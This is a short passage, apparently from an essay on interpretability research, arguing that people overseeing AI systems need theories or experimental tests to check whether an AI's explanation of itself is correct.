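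Their last argument, which depends less on forecasts, is that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves, and that a theory people can follow would give them somewhere to start. An AI system might produce a correct explanation of itself, but its overseers would still need a way to tell that it was correct. The agents studied by Khan and colleagues failed most often at testing explanations. People might be able to check an explanation without a complete theory of deep learning, by using it to predict the results of new experiments. In that case, they would need better tests more urgently than a better theory, and those tests would also need funding.
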